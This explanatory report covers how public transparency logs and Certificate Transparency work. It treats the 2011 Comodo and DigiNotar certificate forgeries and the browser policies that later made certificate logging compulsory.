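# Certificate Transparency and Other Public Transparency Logs as Models for Records of AI Agents

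## How a public transparency log works

A transparency log is a public list that its operator can add to but cannot secretly alter. Anyone can read it and use a short calculation to find out whether it contains a given entry and whether the operator has changed or removed anything since an earlier check. Certificate Transparency, the oldest large example, has for more than a decade recorded the certificates that identify websites. Other logs hold software packages, phone firmware and the keys that people use for encrypted messaging. Since 2025, engineers and researchers have proposed similar logs for AI agents, which are AI systems that act on someone's behalf. These logs would record the agents' identities, actions and commitments.

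### What a log is for

Transparency logs address cases where the party that acts on a statement usually cannot tell whether it is true, and the party that could tell may never see it. *How to design a verifiable system*, Transparency.dev's guide for people who build logs, gives the example of an invented phone maker, PhoneCo. A phone installs an update because the file carries PhoneCo's digital signature. If a thief steals the signing key, signs a malicious version and sends it to a single victim, the victim's phone accepts it. PhoneCo's engineers would know at once that they had not made the file, but they never see it.

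A log closes the gap if phones refuse any update that is missing from it. The thief then has to publish the malicious update or give up, and PhoneCo's engineers can find it by reading the list. Transparency.dev's *Witness* (2025), the documentation of a program discussed below, calls this property discoverability, meaning that whatever one user relies on will eventually reach somebody able to check it. A public log is also a deterrent. *Claimant Model In-Depth*, written by the developers of the log software Trillian, notes that someone might coerce a company into making one false statement in private, "just this one time", whereas a false statement in a public forum would start an investigation.

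None of this makes the entries true. As Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* puts it, "Lies can also be recorded in logs." The malicious update would be in the log with a valid proof, and the phone would install it. PhoneCo would then have a chance to discover the update, and how much harm that prevents depends on how soon someone looks. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a technical specification by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, similarly states that logs do not prevent certificates from being wrongly issued, and only ensure that interested parties can detect them. *What Makes a Log Transparent?* (Lavagnino, 2026) also treats logs as a means of detecting problems, and proposes a general formal framework for reasoning about them, which the field has mostly lacked.

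### Hashes, signatures and the Merkle tree

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for the common function SHA-256. The same input always gives the same output, and changing one letter of the input gives a completely different output. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output, so a hash can serve as a fingerprint of the data.

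A signer computes a digital signature from a message and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature was made with that private key for exactly that message. The signer cannot easily disown the message later without claiming that somebody stole the key.

A Merkle tree condenses a whole list into one hash. The log operator, the organisation that runs the log, hashes every entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single value remains, the root hash. With eight entries the tree looks like this, where the digits after each *h* show which entries the hash covers:

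```
                       root
                /                \
           h1234                  h5678
          /     \                /     \
       h12       h34          h56       h78
      /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
     h1   h2   h3   h4      h5   h6   h7   h8
```

If entry 2 changes, h2 changes, and so do h12, h1234 and the root. When the number of entries is not a power of two, the left branch takes the largest power of two below that number, so six entries split into four and two. Laurie and colleagues also add one marker byte before hashing an entry and a different one before hashing a pair, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry. Their tree is essentially one that Crosby and Wallach had already described in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* for an untrusted record-keeper, with outside auditors who demand proof that old entries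 are still there.

### The two proofs

An inclusion proof is a short list of hashes showing that an entry is in the log. Suppose a phone has entry 3 and the root hash of the eight-entry log. The operator sends three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The phone then

1. hashes entry 3 to get h3;
2. combines h3 with h4 to get h34;
3. combines h12 with h34 to get h1234;
4. combines h1234 with h5678, and compares the result with the root hash.

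If the two match, entry 3 is in the log. To fake a proof for an absent entry, the operator would have to find other hashes that lead to the same root, which would mean breaking the hash function.

A consistency proof is a short list of hashes showing that a later state of the log only added entries to an earlier one. Suppose an observer noted the root when the log had six entries, and the log now has eight. The operator again sends three hashes: h56, h78 and h1234. The observer checks that combining h1234 with h56 gives the old root. The observer then combines h56 with h78 to get h5678, and checks that combining h1234 with h5678 gives the new root. If both checks pass, the first six entries are unchanged, because h1234 and h56 go into both roots.

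If the operator had rewritten entry 2 in the meantime, the new root would be computed from an altered h1234. The original h1234 would then reproduce only the old root, and the altered one only the new root, so neither value would pass both checks.

The proofs stay small as the log grows, since each doubling adds one level to the tree and one hash to the longest inclusion proof. That proof has about ten hashes for a log of a thousand entries and about 30 for a billion, which is 960 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. Laurie and colleagues give an upper limit of one more hash for a consistency proof, or 31 for a log of a billion entries. A phone can check either proof in an instant without downloading the other entries.

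### The checkpoint

Both proofs end in a comparison with a root hash, so the checker needs a root hash that the operator cannot later disown. The operator therefore signs a statement of the log's size and root hash, called a checkpoint (or a "signed tree head" in Certificate Transparency). Transparency.dev reproduces a checkpoint from the log for the software on Google's Pixel phones. It is a few lines of text that give the log's name, its size (611 entries), its root hash, and the signatures.

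According to Transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*, the operator's signature stops anyone from tampering with the root hash on its way to the user and makes misbehaviour undeniable. An auditor who finds two contradictory checkpoints can show that the operator signed both.

An operator can rewrite an entry, recompute every hash above it and sign the new root, and the resulting tree will still be well formed. Others can detect the change only by comparing the new root with one from an earlier checkpoint, so somebody must have kept that checkpoint. Transparency.dev therefore advises honest operators to spread their checkpoints widely and users to keep copies.

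### Six roles, and what happens without them

Six roles make a log useful, though one organisation can fill several. For example, PhoneCo's engineers could both submit their releases and monitor the list for releases that are not theirs.

The **submitter** sends statements to the log. If submission is voluntary, dishonest parties can stay out of the log, so the pressure to submit has to come from whoever uses the statements. Laurie and colleagues expected certificate issuers to log their certificates because browsers would eventually reject unlogged ones.

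The **log operator** appends entries, signs checkpoints, and supplies entries and proofs to anyone who asks. Without an operator, each statement would pass privately from its maker to its user, and PhoneCo would have nowhere to look. The submitter and operator may be the same party. *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, by Filippo Valsorda, describes a small service he built for looking up people's encryption keys. The service logs its own answers so that people can use the log to hold its operator to account.

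The **relying party** is whoever acts on a logged item, like the phone that installs an update. It must require proof that the item was logged before acting on it. Otherwise, the thief can send an unlogged update and leave no trace in the log. In Valsorda's system, the answer includes the proof, and the user's software checks it without contacting the log again. In his example, the proof for the second entry in a log of two needs only one hash.

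The **monitor** reads the entries and looks for ones that should not exist. Without monitors, the malicious update is public but nobody notices it. Valsorda compares an unmonitored log to backups that nobody ever restores. The phone installs an update before monitors have checked it, and their later check justifies trusting the update in the meantime.

The **auditor** checks the operator's conduct by verifying proofs and promises. Without auditors, an operator could drop or rewrite an entry, and nobody would make the comparison that reveals it. Some logs answer a submission with a signed promise to add the entry within a deadline, which is 24 hours in Certificate Transparency. Trillian's developers observe that somebody must verify each promise, that having every browser verify every promise is generally not feasible, and that new logs should avoid promises unless they really need them.

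A **witness** is an independent party that signs a checkpoint only if it is consistent with the last one the witness saw from that log. Without witnesses or a substitute, an operator could show phones one list and monitors another, each with valid proofs. This attack is called a split view.

Trillian's developers note that people dispute the exact definitions of some Certificate Transparency terms, including "auditor" and "monitor". Laurie and colleagues let a monitor check both the log and its entries, while Transparency.dev gives both tasks to the auditor. It is clearer to separate the two tasks, whoever performs them, because they require different knowledge.

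### Checking the log and checking its entries

Transparency.dev separates four things that people mean when they speak of verifying a log:

- that an entry is in the log;
- that the log has only grown since an earlier checkpoint;
- that all users see the same entries;
- that the entries themselves contain no sign of wrongdoing.

The checks for inclusion, growth and a common view test the log operator, who can be caught failing any of them, while examining the entries tests whoever made the statements. People often do only some of these checks and believe they have verified the log. Examining the entries is the easiest check to leave out, because free software libraries perform the others on any log that uses the standard checkpoint format, whatever the entries are about. Judging an entry takes someone who understands it and knows the facts behind it.

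Who that is varies widely among four logs that Transparency.dev describes. The Go checksum database records packages for the Go programming language, Sigstore records software signatures, and the USB armory is a computer the size of a memory stick.

| Log | What an entry records | Who can recognise a bad entry |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate Transparency | A certificate linking a key to a website | Only the owner of the domain |
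| Go checksum database | A package's name, version and hash | Anyone, by looking for a version with two different hashes |
| Sigstore | An identity, a certificate and a signature | Only the owner of the identity |
| USB armory firmware log | The source code version, the build tools and the hash of the finished program | Anyone who rebuilds the program and compares hashes |

Entries that anyone can check are safer, because a single diligent stranger protects everybody. Entries for certificates and Sigstore signatures go effectively unexamined if their owners never look at them. Even when anyone can check an entry, the check verifies only what the entry records. A Go package containing malicious code passes if its hash is the same for everyone, because the check establishes only that everyone gets the same code.

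A monitor interested in a single name has to download every entry, because an ordinary log offers no proof that a search returned every match, and a dishonest operator could leave out a bad result. Valsorda considers this download tolerable for his small service but a scaling problem for certificates. He and others are working on an index that provides proof that its results are complete, which he expects to be ready for production before the end of 2026. In the first version of his service, the operator could also hide recent entries from monitors by giving them an old checkpoint. Checking the dates on the witnesses' signatures prevents this. An inclusion proof shows a relying party that a key is in the log, but the owner may since have replaced that key.

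Log entries are permanent, which makes the log trustworthy but also means that its designer has to decide in advance what they contain. Valsorda calls the design of the entry the most important part of the process. Entries need enough information for monitors to pick out the ones that concern them, but any private data they include is published and cannot be withdrawn later. Valsorda's first draft would have published every user's email address, while the final one stores cryptographic stand-ins for the addresses and the keys.

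Monitors cannot check some statements, whatever format the designer chooses. Trillian's developers require that a claim be falsifiable, meaning that someone could in principle show it to be false. The slides of OpenSSF's *The Architecture of Accountability* (2026), a talk on software transparency, give "Vim is better than Emacs", a comparison of two text editors, as an example of a claim that fails this test. A log could prove that somebody made that claim, but no monitor could show it to be false.

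When a monitor finds a false entry, the log cannot correct it. Laurie and colleagues leave the response outside their specification and point to existing remedies. The issuer can revoke the certificate, or the software makers who maintain lists of trusted issuers can remove the issuer from those lists. Laurie and colleagues also concede that a certificate can have a valid promise from a log and still be bad, because the right monitor had not checked yet or because the issuer refused to revoke it.

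## The forged certificates of 2011 and the design of Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency grew out of two break-ins in 2011. In each, an intruder obtained valid certificates for other people's websites, including Google's. The second intruder spied on users in Iran for weeks before anybody noticed.

### How any one company could vouch for any website

A browser that connects to a bank has to verify that the public key it receives belongs to the bank and not to someone intercepting the connection. The bank's site therefore sends a certificate, a small file that ties the site's name to its key. The file carries the signature of a certificate authority (CA), an organisation that certifies which key belongs to which website. Every browser has a list of trusted CAs and accepts a certificate if a chain of signatures leads back to one of them.

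In 2011 that list did not specify which CA could issue certificates for which site. If the bank bought its certificate from one CA, browsers would still accept a certificate for the bank from any other, in any country. The bank's customers therefore depended on the least careful CA on the list, however carefully the bank chose its own.

An attacker with a forged certificate also has to steer the victim's connection to a machine the attacker controls. One way is to corrupt the answers of the domain name system (DNS), the directory that turns website names into network addresses. In this man-in-the-middle attack, the attacker's machine presents the forged certificate, reads the traffic and can pass it on to the real site, so the victim notices nothing.

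A CA can revoke a certificate that it should not have signed, and most browsers check the CA's status server to see whether a certificate is still good. But an attacker who controls the network can block that check, and browsers in 2011 normally continued the connection if they received no response.

### Comodo, March 2011

On 15 March 2011 an attacker broke into an account at a partner firm that ordered certificates from Comodo, a large CA. According to Comodo's *Report of incident on 15-MAR-2011* (2011), the attacker came with a list of targets and ordered nine certificates. The certificates were for sites belonging to Google, Yahoo, Skype, Microsoft and Mozilla, and for "global trustee", which is not a website.

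According to Mozilla's *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011), an internal check at Comodo caught the orders almost immediately, and Comodo revoked all nine certificates. Comodo was sure the attacker had received one of them, for Yahoo's login page, because somebody tested it on a site in Iran. Comodo's status server reported it as revoked.

Comodo concluded from circumstantial evidence that a state was probably behind the attack. The traffic came mainly from Iran, the targets were communication services rather than banks, and using the certificates required control over DNS. Readers of Mozilla's report pointed to an online message whose writer claimed to be a hacker working alone.

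Although Comodo had reacted quickly, Mozilla did not want to rely on revocation. It learned of the forgeries on the evening of 16 March and blocked their serial numbers in new versions of Firefox, released on 22 March. It told the public only then, fearing that the attackers would otherwise block its updates, and later called this silence the wrong decision.

Mozilla could also have advised users to stop trusting Comodo altogether, but that risked breaking a significant part of the legitimate web. Blocking only the partner's certificates was difficult because Comodo had signed them directly with its root, the key at the top of the chain. Mozilla asked Comodo to give each partner a separate intermediate key in future, so that browsers could block one partner without blocking the others.

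### DigiNotar, summer 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch CA that also issued certificates for the Dutch government's online services. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report by the security company Fox-IT, reconstructs the break-in at DigiNotar.

| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June | An intruder enters DigiNotar's web servers |
| 1 July | The intruder reaches the part of the network that holds the certificate-signing servers |
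| 10 July | The intruder obtains the first forged certificates, including one for every address under google.com |
| 19 July | DigiNotar repairs a broken routine check, which reveals forgeries, and begins revoking those it can find |
| End of July | DigiNotar's staff believe that they have contained the incident |
| 4 August | Mass interception of Google's users in Iran begins |
| 28 August | A Gmail user posts a browser warning on a Google support forum |
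| 29 August | DigiNotar revokes the Google certificate |
| 3 September | The Dutch government withdraws its trust in DigiNotar, and most browser makers that have not yet done so follow |
| 20 September | A court declares DigiNotar bankrupt |

Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 forged certificates for 53 different names, including Facebook, Skype, the CIA and several CAs besides DigiNotar, but warn that the list is incomplete. The intruder had taken over all eight signing servers, and DigiNotar generally kept its log files on those machines. Because the intruder had tampered with the records, investigators could treat a suspicious entry as a sign of forgery but could not rule out forgery when they found none. DigiNotar therefore could not draw up a full list of certificates to revoke. It missed the Google certificate, whose serial number investigators later found only in a deleted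 file.

When browsers checked this certificate with DigiNotar's status server, the server returned "good", the standard response for an unknown serial number. It did so 654,313 times between 30 July and 29 August, to 298,140 network addresses. About 95% of the addresses were in Iran, and a sample of the rest consisted mainly of relays that people use to hide their location. The number of addresses only roughly indicates the number of victims, because several people can share one address, one person can use several, and some old browsers never checked certificate status.

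The attackers could probably read victims' email and steal their passwords, and with access to a mailbox they could reset the owner's passwords on other services. PBS's *Internet Security Attacks on Iran Google Users Went Undetected for 2 Months* (2011) described the accounts as vulnerable for nearly two months. The forged certificate existed for seven weeks before the warning of 28 August, and the mass interception lasted for roughly the second half of that period.

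DigiNotar had known about the break-in for 40 days by then. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, criticises the company for not promptly telling its customers or the authorities. The forgery was discovered only because Google made both the website under attack and the browser one of the victims was using. In May, *Public key pinning* (2011), a post on the Google engineer Adam Langley's blog, ImperialViolet, had announced a new check in Google's Chrome browser. For most Google sites, Chrome would accept only certificates whose chain included a key from a short built-in list. The list included keys of Verisign and GeoTrust but not DigiNotar's, so Chrome blocked the forged site, and a customer of an Iranian internet provider asked on the forum whether this was an attack.

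Iranians who commented on Google's *An update on attempted man-in-the-middle attacks* (2011) complained that US export rules kept them from downloading Chrome. Chrome would probably have accepted any of the attackers' 14 Facebook certificates, because its built-in lists covered few sites beyond Google's. The status server had also received small numbers of requests about eight other certificates, which Hoogstraaten and colleagues could not find. They think the requests may have come from smaller attacks or from the attacker's own tests.

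### The rival remedies

Some readers of Mozilla's report on Comodo wanted CAs to make extra checks before issuing certificates. Daniel Veditz replied that such checks fail if an intruder controls the CA, and that a check in the browser, independent of the CA, showed more promise. Four proposals from that time took this approach.

**Key pinning** extended the check that had exposed DigiNotar. Google could not keep a built-in list for the whole web, because sites joined by emailing its engineers, a process that Palmer, in *Certificate Pinning via HSTS*, acknowledged "does not scale". Evans and Palmer (2011), in *Certificate Pinning Extension for HSTS*, proposed that each site tell visiting browsers which keys to remember and for how long. The browser would then reject any certificate that did not lead back to one of those keys. This left a user's first visit unprotected, and a site that lost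 its pinned keys or changed them carelessly would lock out its own visitors until the pins expired. The few browsers that supported the scheme had dropped it by 2019 because of outages and complexity, according to *Certificate and Public Key Pinning*, a guide from the software security non-profit OWASP.

**Convergence**, by the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike, replaced the CAs with servers called notaries. A browser would ask several notaries around the world which certificate they saw for a site, and an attack confined to one country would make their answers differ. The notaries could learn which sites people visited, although Convergence tried to hide this. They would also have had to answer requests from every user of any browser that adopted the system, which was one of the main reasons Chrome did not include it.

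**Sovereign Keys**, proposed by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, was the most similar to Certificate Transparency because it also used a public append-only list. A domain's owner would register a long-lived key in the list, and browsers would accept a certificate for that domain only if the key had approved it. An owner who lost the key could lose the ability to run a secure site at that domain. No major browser adopted the proposal.

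**DNS-based certificates**, standardised as DANE, let a domain's owner publish the correct key in the DNS. This works only if the DNS records are signed using DNSSEC. Few domains had signed records, and many home routers and office networks failed to pass them on. The scheme also moved trust from the CAs to the organisations that run the DNS, some of which answer to governments.

Each of these remedies gave the browser a second source to check against and required it to block the site if the two disagreed. Honest sites often change their keys, so a difference is weak evidence of an attack. One commenter on Google's notice used a Firefox extension that warned of changed certificates. It had raised many warnings about Google's sites for weeks, but Google itself used a mix of certificates, which made a suspicious change hard to spot.

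### Making every usable certificate public

Less than three months after the forum post, Laurie and Langley (2011), in *Certificate Authority Transparency and Auditability*, aimed instead to make it impossible, or at least very difficult, for a CA to issue a certificate for a domain without the owner's knowledge. Protecting users from bad certificates was a secondary goal. In talk notes published on ImperialViolet as *Certificate Transparency* (2012), Langley argued that certificates are public statements that everyone trusts, yet they are not on public record as a company's address and directors are. He knew Google's real certificates but had no way of knowing whether others existed.

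Langley and his colleagues did not expect pinning to last, and their plan required less of the browser, which only has to check that a certificate is public, as the phones do with PhoneCo's updates. The domain's owner judges whether the certificate is genuine.

*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) turned the plan into a specification. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, published it as an experimental document, RFC 6962. A CA sends each certificate to a log and immediately receives a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), which is the log's promise to include the certificate. The site shows the SCT along with the certificate, and browsers are meant to reject certificates without one. The 2011 plan had called for a proof of inclusion with each certificate. A promise is weaker than a proof, but the CA does not have to wait for the log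 to update its tree.

Several rules make it hard for a CA to deny what it has done. A log accepts a certificate only if its signatures lead back to a known CA, and it must store the whole chain, so a CA cannot avoid blame by submitting only part of it. Requiring a known CA also keeps out spam, but it excludes DNS-based certificates, which need no CA. A CA may log a draft, called a precertificate, before it issues the certificate itself. The precertificate contains a marker that makes it unusable, but the specification treats a wrongly signed precertificate as seriously as a wrongly issued certificate. Log operators may not attach conditions to reading the log.

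The threat model covers dishonest logs as well as bad certificates, and the specification calls the logs "untrusted".

| What goes wrong | What the design provides | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| A CA signs a false certificate and nobody logs it | Browsers reject it | Browsers that insist on an SCT |
| A CA signs a false certificate and somebody logs it | It becomes public within the promised time | A domain owner, or someone acting for the owner, who reads the log |
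| A log gives an SCT and never adds the certificate | The log cannot produce an inclusion proof, and the SCT proves that it broke its promise | Someone who asks for the proof |
| A log shows different contents to different parties | Two contradictory checkpoints prove the fraud | Users of the log who compare checkpoints, by a method that the specification leaves open |

The third row raises a privacy problem, because a browser that asks a log about a certificate reveals which site its user is visiting. Laurie and colleagues suggest asking a trusted auditor instead, or requesting proofs for a batch of certificates at once.

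If these rules had applied in July 2011, they would not have stopped the intruder at DigiNotar. Anyone may submit a certificate, so the intruder could have logged the Google forgery and attached the SCT. But with the 24-hour limit that logs later adopted, the forgery would have been public by 11 July, eight days before DigiNotar noticed anything and more than three weeks before the mass interception. Google would have had to monitor the logs to notice it. Every forgery that browsers would accept would also have been in a record outside the intruder's control, so investigators could have counted them. However, an attacker who needs only a few hours with one person's mailbox could finish before the entry appeared, and the victim would gain little except the chance to find out afterwards.

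The specification leaves monitoring the logs to domain owners or anyone else who chooses to do it. A large company can assign staff to this, but the owner of a small site may never have heard of the logs. The CA that made the mistake is still responsible for revoking the certificate, even though Mozilla had not considered revocation sufficient in the Comodo case.

The browser makers punish CAs, since they decide which ones to trust. In 2011 they removed DigiNotar, which had concealed its break-in and could not say which certificates it had signed. They continued to trust Comodo, which had reported its forged certificates to them promptly and was too widely used to remove without breaking many legitimate sites. One reader of Mozilla's report compared Comodo to a bank that is too big to fail.

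## How browsers made certificate logging compulsory

Chrome first penalised unlogged certificates in 2015, and Apple and Mozilla later added their own checks. In June 2026 Google made logging mandatory for the CAs that Chrome trusts.

### One certificate, from order to browser

Suppose that a bakery orders a certificate for its website. The CA signs the finished certificate, so it cannot insert an SCT afterwards, but a log has to see the contents before it can sign an SCT for them. The precertificate solves this problem. agwa.name's *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (2025), a post by Andrew Ayer, whose company SSLMate monitors the logs, describes the main steps. For the bakery they are:

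1. The CA checks that the bakery controls the domain, then signs a precertificate. It contains the domain, the key and the dates of the planned certificate, together with the "poison extension", a marker that makes browsers reject it.
2. The CA sends the precertificate to several logs.
3. Each log returns an SCT, which consists mainly of the time and the log's signature over the certificate's details.
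4. The CA signs the final certificate, which has the same details but contains the SCTs instead of the marker.
5. A customer's browser checks the CA's signature and the domain name. It then checks each SCT against its list of recognised logs and shows an error page if too few are valid.

Under *Precertificate Profile*, a section of the industry's rules for CAs, anyone may treat a signed precertificate as evidence that the matching certificate exists.

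An SCT is a log's promise to add a certificate, but it doesn't prove that the certificate was added because it contains no hashes from the log's tree. The log has up to 24 hours to add the entry, or one minute under a newer design, and the page loads whether or not the log does so. In *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*, Mozilla engineer Keeler (2025) explained that Firefox verifies SCTs as "counter-signatures" and does no work with Merkle trees. Keeler largely agreed with critics who find the design complicated for the modest security it delivers in practice.

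If an intruder forged a certificate for the bakery, and two log operators signed SCTs for it but left it out of their logs, browsers would accept the forgery. The bakery would not find it even by reading every log. Ristić (2022) points out in *Chrome Removes "One Google Log" Requirement from Its CT Policy* that the usual test of a log is to submit certificates and see whether they appear, and a log that hides only one forgery passes it. Several CAs run logs, and a dishonest one would need only one other log operator as an accomplice.

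Pierre Barre, who had written a log program, replied to Keeler that a log can add the entry before signing the SCT, as his does. That removes the delay, but the browser still receives only a signature and cannot tell whether the log added the entry. Barre accepted this as the one criticism that remained valid.

### Chrome's rule

Under Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, a certificate with SCTs inside it has to meet three conditions:

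- It has SCTs from at least two different logs if it is valid for 180 days or less, and from at least three if it is valid for longer.
- At least two of those SCTs come from different log operators.
- At least one comes from a log in good standing when the browser checks it.

A log is in good standing if its state is Qualified, Usable or ReadOnly. Google and Apple use the same names for the states through which a log passes:

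| State | Meaning | Do its SCTs count in Chrome? |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | The operator has applied and the vendor is testing the log | No |
| Qualified | The vendor has accepted the log, but browsers that have not updated may not know it | Yes, if the browser knows the log |
| Usable | CAs can rely on the log | Yes |
| ReadOnly | The log takes no new certificates | Yes |
| Retired | The vendor has stopped trusting the log for new certificates | Yes, if the log issued them before it retired, but not alone |
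| Rejected | The vendor does not trust the log | No |

SCTs from retired logs count because a CA cannot replace an SCT inside a certificate that it has already signed. If they did not count, the failure of one log could break every site that relied on it. A site can also send SCTs separately when a browser connects, though few web servers support this. It then needs two SCTs, from logs in good standing run by different operators, whatever the certificate's lifetime.

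Google publishes a new list of logs every day. If a copy of Chrome has a list more than 70 days old, it stops enforcing the rule, because it might otherwise reject valid certificates recorded in logs missing from its list. The limit also lets CAs work out when a new log is safe to use, since 70 days after a log qualifies, every copy of Chrome that still enforces the rule has that log on its list. However, a copy that has gone ten weeks without updates accepts unlogged certificates. Firefox has the same limit, but Tong (2026), in *Question Regarding CT Log List Validity in Apple's CT Policy*, could find none in Apple's published rules.

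CAs can easily get the states wrong, as many did in late 2025. A log accepts only certificates that expire within a set period, typically six months long, so CAs regularly have to switch to new logs. Certificates could then last 398 days, so logs for the first half of 2027 had to be Usable by 29 November 2025. Google added two of its own logs to Chrome 40 days late because somebody had set a 70-day timer instead of a 30-day one. Two of DigiCert's logs were missing from Apple's list, and Ayer could not discover why. Plenty of other logs were ready, and a CA only had to download Chrome's and Apple's lists and pick logs marked Usable in both. Yet Ayer found 16 CAs that had issued certificates relying on logs that were not Usable everywhere. Five had fixed their systems by the time he published his post.

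One of the 16, IdenTrust, later reported publicly that it had begun using one of Google's late logs at 17:40 on 2 December (IdenTrust, 2025). At 18:00 a customer reported that Chrome was rejecting its new certificate, and IdenTrust dropped the log 49 minutes later. It had issued 49 certificates in that time, 46 of them for its own use.

### How the penalty grew

From 1 January 2015, Chrome required logging only for Extended Validation certificates, for which a CA also checks the organisation's identity. An unlogged one lost its special status in the browser, but visitors saw no warning. From 1 June 2016, Chrome rejected unlogged new certificates from Symantec, a large CA that had issued certificates improperly. It extended this to all CAs for certificates issued after 30 April 2018, and visitors to a site without enough SCTs have since seen a full-page warning. Each step applied only to new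 certificates, so owners of older ones did not have to replace them. The dates for the early steps come from the documentation of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome.

Apple applied its own rule to certificates issued from 15 October 2018. According to DigiCert (2018), Apple took its first list of approved logs from Chrome's, but it now runs a separate approval process. *Apple's Next CT Policy Update* (Wilson, 2021) announced a stricter version for certificates issued from 21 April 2021. Certificates valid for more than 180 days would need three SCTs, which could not all come from one operator. Previously, two had been enough for certificates valid for less than 15 months. The third SCT was meant to protect long-lived certificates if a log failed. Hardenize's *Certificate Transparency Policies Diverge with Apple's Update* found that CAs were breaking the new rule despite months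 of notice. Some CAs had ignored it, and some developers had apparently read "180 days" as six calendar months, which can be up to four days longer.

Firefox took much longer. It began enforcing Certificate Transparency on desktop with version 135 in February 2025, and essentially requires two SCTs. Mozilla's *Firefox for Android Release Notes* (2025) announced enforcement on Android with version 145 in November. Soon afterwards, an unconfirmed bug report, *CT not enforced if no SCTs is sent*, described a test site without SCTs that still loaded on Android.

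In May 2026 Chrome also stopped accepting SCTs delivered through OCSP. A CA could put SCTs in its OCSP response, the signed answer from its status server, and the site would pass the response on to the browser. DeBlasio (2026), in *Change to Chrome's CT policy*, announced that these SCTs would stop counting in Chrome 148, due on 5 May. They accounted for far fewer than one in ten million connections, and industry rules had made OCSP optional for CAs two years earlier.

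### Logging as a duty of CAs

Until 2026, browser rules allowed CAs to issue unlogged certificates. Browsers that checked for logging rejected these certificates, but software that didn't check accepted them. DigiCert let customers opt out of logging, and some did to keep domain names private. Google still does not treat a certificate with too few SCTs as mis-issued, so a CA that issues one does not have to explain the mistake publicly. Ayer complained that the causes of the failures in December would probably never be made public.

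Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) added a requirement that, from 15 June 2026, CAs submit every precertificate for a website to at least one log that Chrome lists as Qualified or Usable before issuing the matching certificate. The policy only recommends logging the final certificate as well. DigiCert (2026) overstated the policy by telling its customers that Google required both, and it ended its opt-out on 1 June. Read literally, the requirement does not cover a CA that never makes a precertificate.

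This obligation is separate from the browser's check. A CA can meet it by using one log, but Chrome will reject the certificate unless it has SCTs from at least two. Too few SCTs cause problems for the site, while a CA that breaches the root program's policy must report the incident publicly and can lose Chrome's trust. CAs report even small breaches. For example, Let's Encrypt (2026) filed a report because it missed the same June deadline for adding a required statement to its own policy document.

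Site owners also lose the choice to keep a certificate's domain names private, because the CA makes them public when it logs the certificate. Chromium's developers rejected every proposal for hiding the names because attackers and dishonest CAs could hide forgeries in the same way. An organisation that wants to keep an internal name secret can use a wildcard certificate, which covers many names without listing them, or set up a private CA, whose certificates only its own devices trust.

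### Who decides

Browser vendors decide which logs and which CAs their software trusts. CAs and browser vendors vote in the CA/Browser Forum, which writes the Baseline Requirements that all publicly trusted CAs must follow.

| Question | Who settles it |
|---|---|
| Which logs count? | Google for Chrome, Firefox and Edge; Apple for its own devices |
| How many SCTs does a certificate need? | Each browser vendor |
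| Must CAs log at all? | Google, through its root program, since June 2026 |
| How long may a certificate last, and how must a CA check who controls a domain? | The CA/Browser Forum |
| Does a browser stop trusting a CA? | Each browser vendor |

Google cannot grant exceptions to the Baseline Requirements, but it can demand more than they do. It also has considerable influence in the Forum. Google's *Moving Forward, Together* (2026) lists several rules that the company proposed or helped draft there, some of which passed without opposition. The company supported the decision to cut the maximum certificate lifetime from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. The limit has been 200 days since March 2026. Once the limit falls below 180 days, no new certificate will need a third SCT.

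The logs also let browser vendors punish a CA more mildly than by removing it outright, which Mozilla decided against for Comodo. Chrome can now set a cut-off date for a CA and reject certificates with later SCTs, while older certificates work until they expire. The CA cannot avoid this by backdating a certificate, because the log sets the date in an SCT. Firmaprofesional, a Spanish CA, reported in 2026 that seven of its CA certificates broke a Chrome rule. It accepted a cut-off at the end of 30 September and did not ask for an exemption.

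### The case for and against the vendors' power

The main argument for this arrangement is that it worked. Chrome could require logging without waiting for agreement from the CAs that logging would expose. Chromium's documentation says the logs revealed problems at many CAs, including some that the CAs had not known about. Somebody also has to test the logs, publish the list and change it quickly when a log fails, and a browser vendor can send an update to its users within days. Google sometimes revises its plans in response to objections. It had proposed removing each CA's root certificate from Chrome after seven years, but extended this to 15 after hearing from CAs and studying the effects.

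Google is involved in almost every stage of certificate logging. It makes the most widely used browser, runs logs, decides which logs count, and owns a CA, Google Trust Services. The CA's staff say they work independently of the Chrome team, but outsiders have to take that on trust. In its *Certificate Transparency Log Policy*, Google reserves the right to remove logs "at any time, and for any reason", and Apple can also retire a log at its discretion. Google's revised expectations of log operators took effect on the day DeBlasio (2025) announced them in *Update to Chrome's CT Log Policy*, though Google would apply them only to later conduct. Because Firefox and Edge use Chrome's list, the wrongly set timer of 2025 delayed Google's two logs in all three browsers.

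Chrome's early "one Google log" rule required every certificate to have an SCT from at least one log run by Google, because there were few log operators at the time. Other operators could not collude to hide a forged certificate from Google, since it also needed an SCT from Google's own log. But the rule made every CA depend on Google's logs, which became a single point of failure.

Chrome stopped requiring the use of a Google log for certificates issued from 15 April 2022. It relied instead on logs run by different operators and on SCT auditing, in which it checks whether the certificates its users encounter are in the logs. According to Ristić, the change made the system more resilient in theory, but the system needed more log operators to become so in practice. Certificates must still use logs on Google's list to work in Chrome, Firefox and Edge.

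### Apps that copied Chrome's list

Some software outside Google's control also came to depend on that list. DeBlasio (2025), in *When log list users go bad*, described how Android apps from McDonald's, Lowe's, UPS, Deutsche Telekom and several banks crashed at launch for tens of millions of users. Android had no SCT check of its own before version 16, so these apps all used the same free library, which one person maintained in his spare time. Each app downloaded Chrome's list whenever it started, and the library crashed if the list's format differed from the one it was written to read. The library had also crashed in 2022, when Google changed the format.

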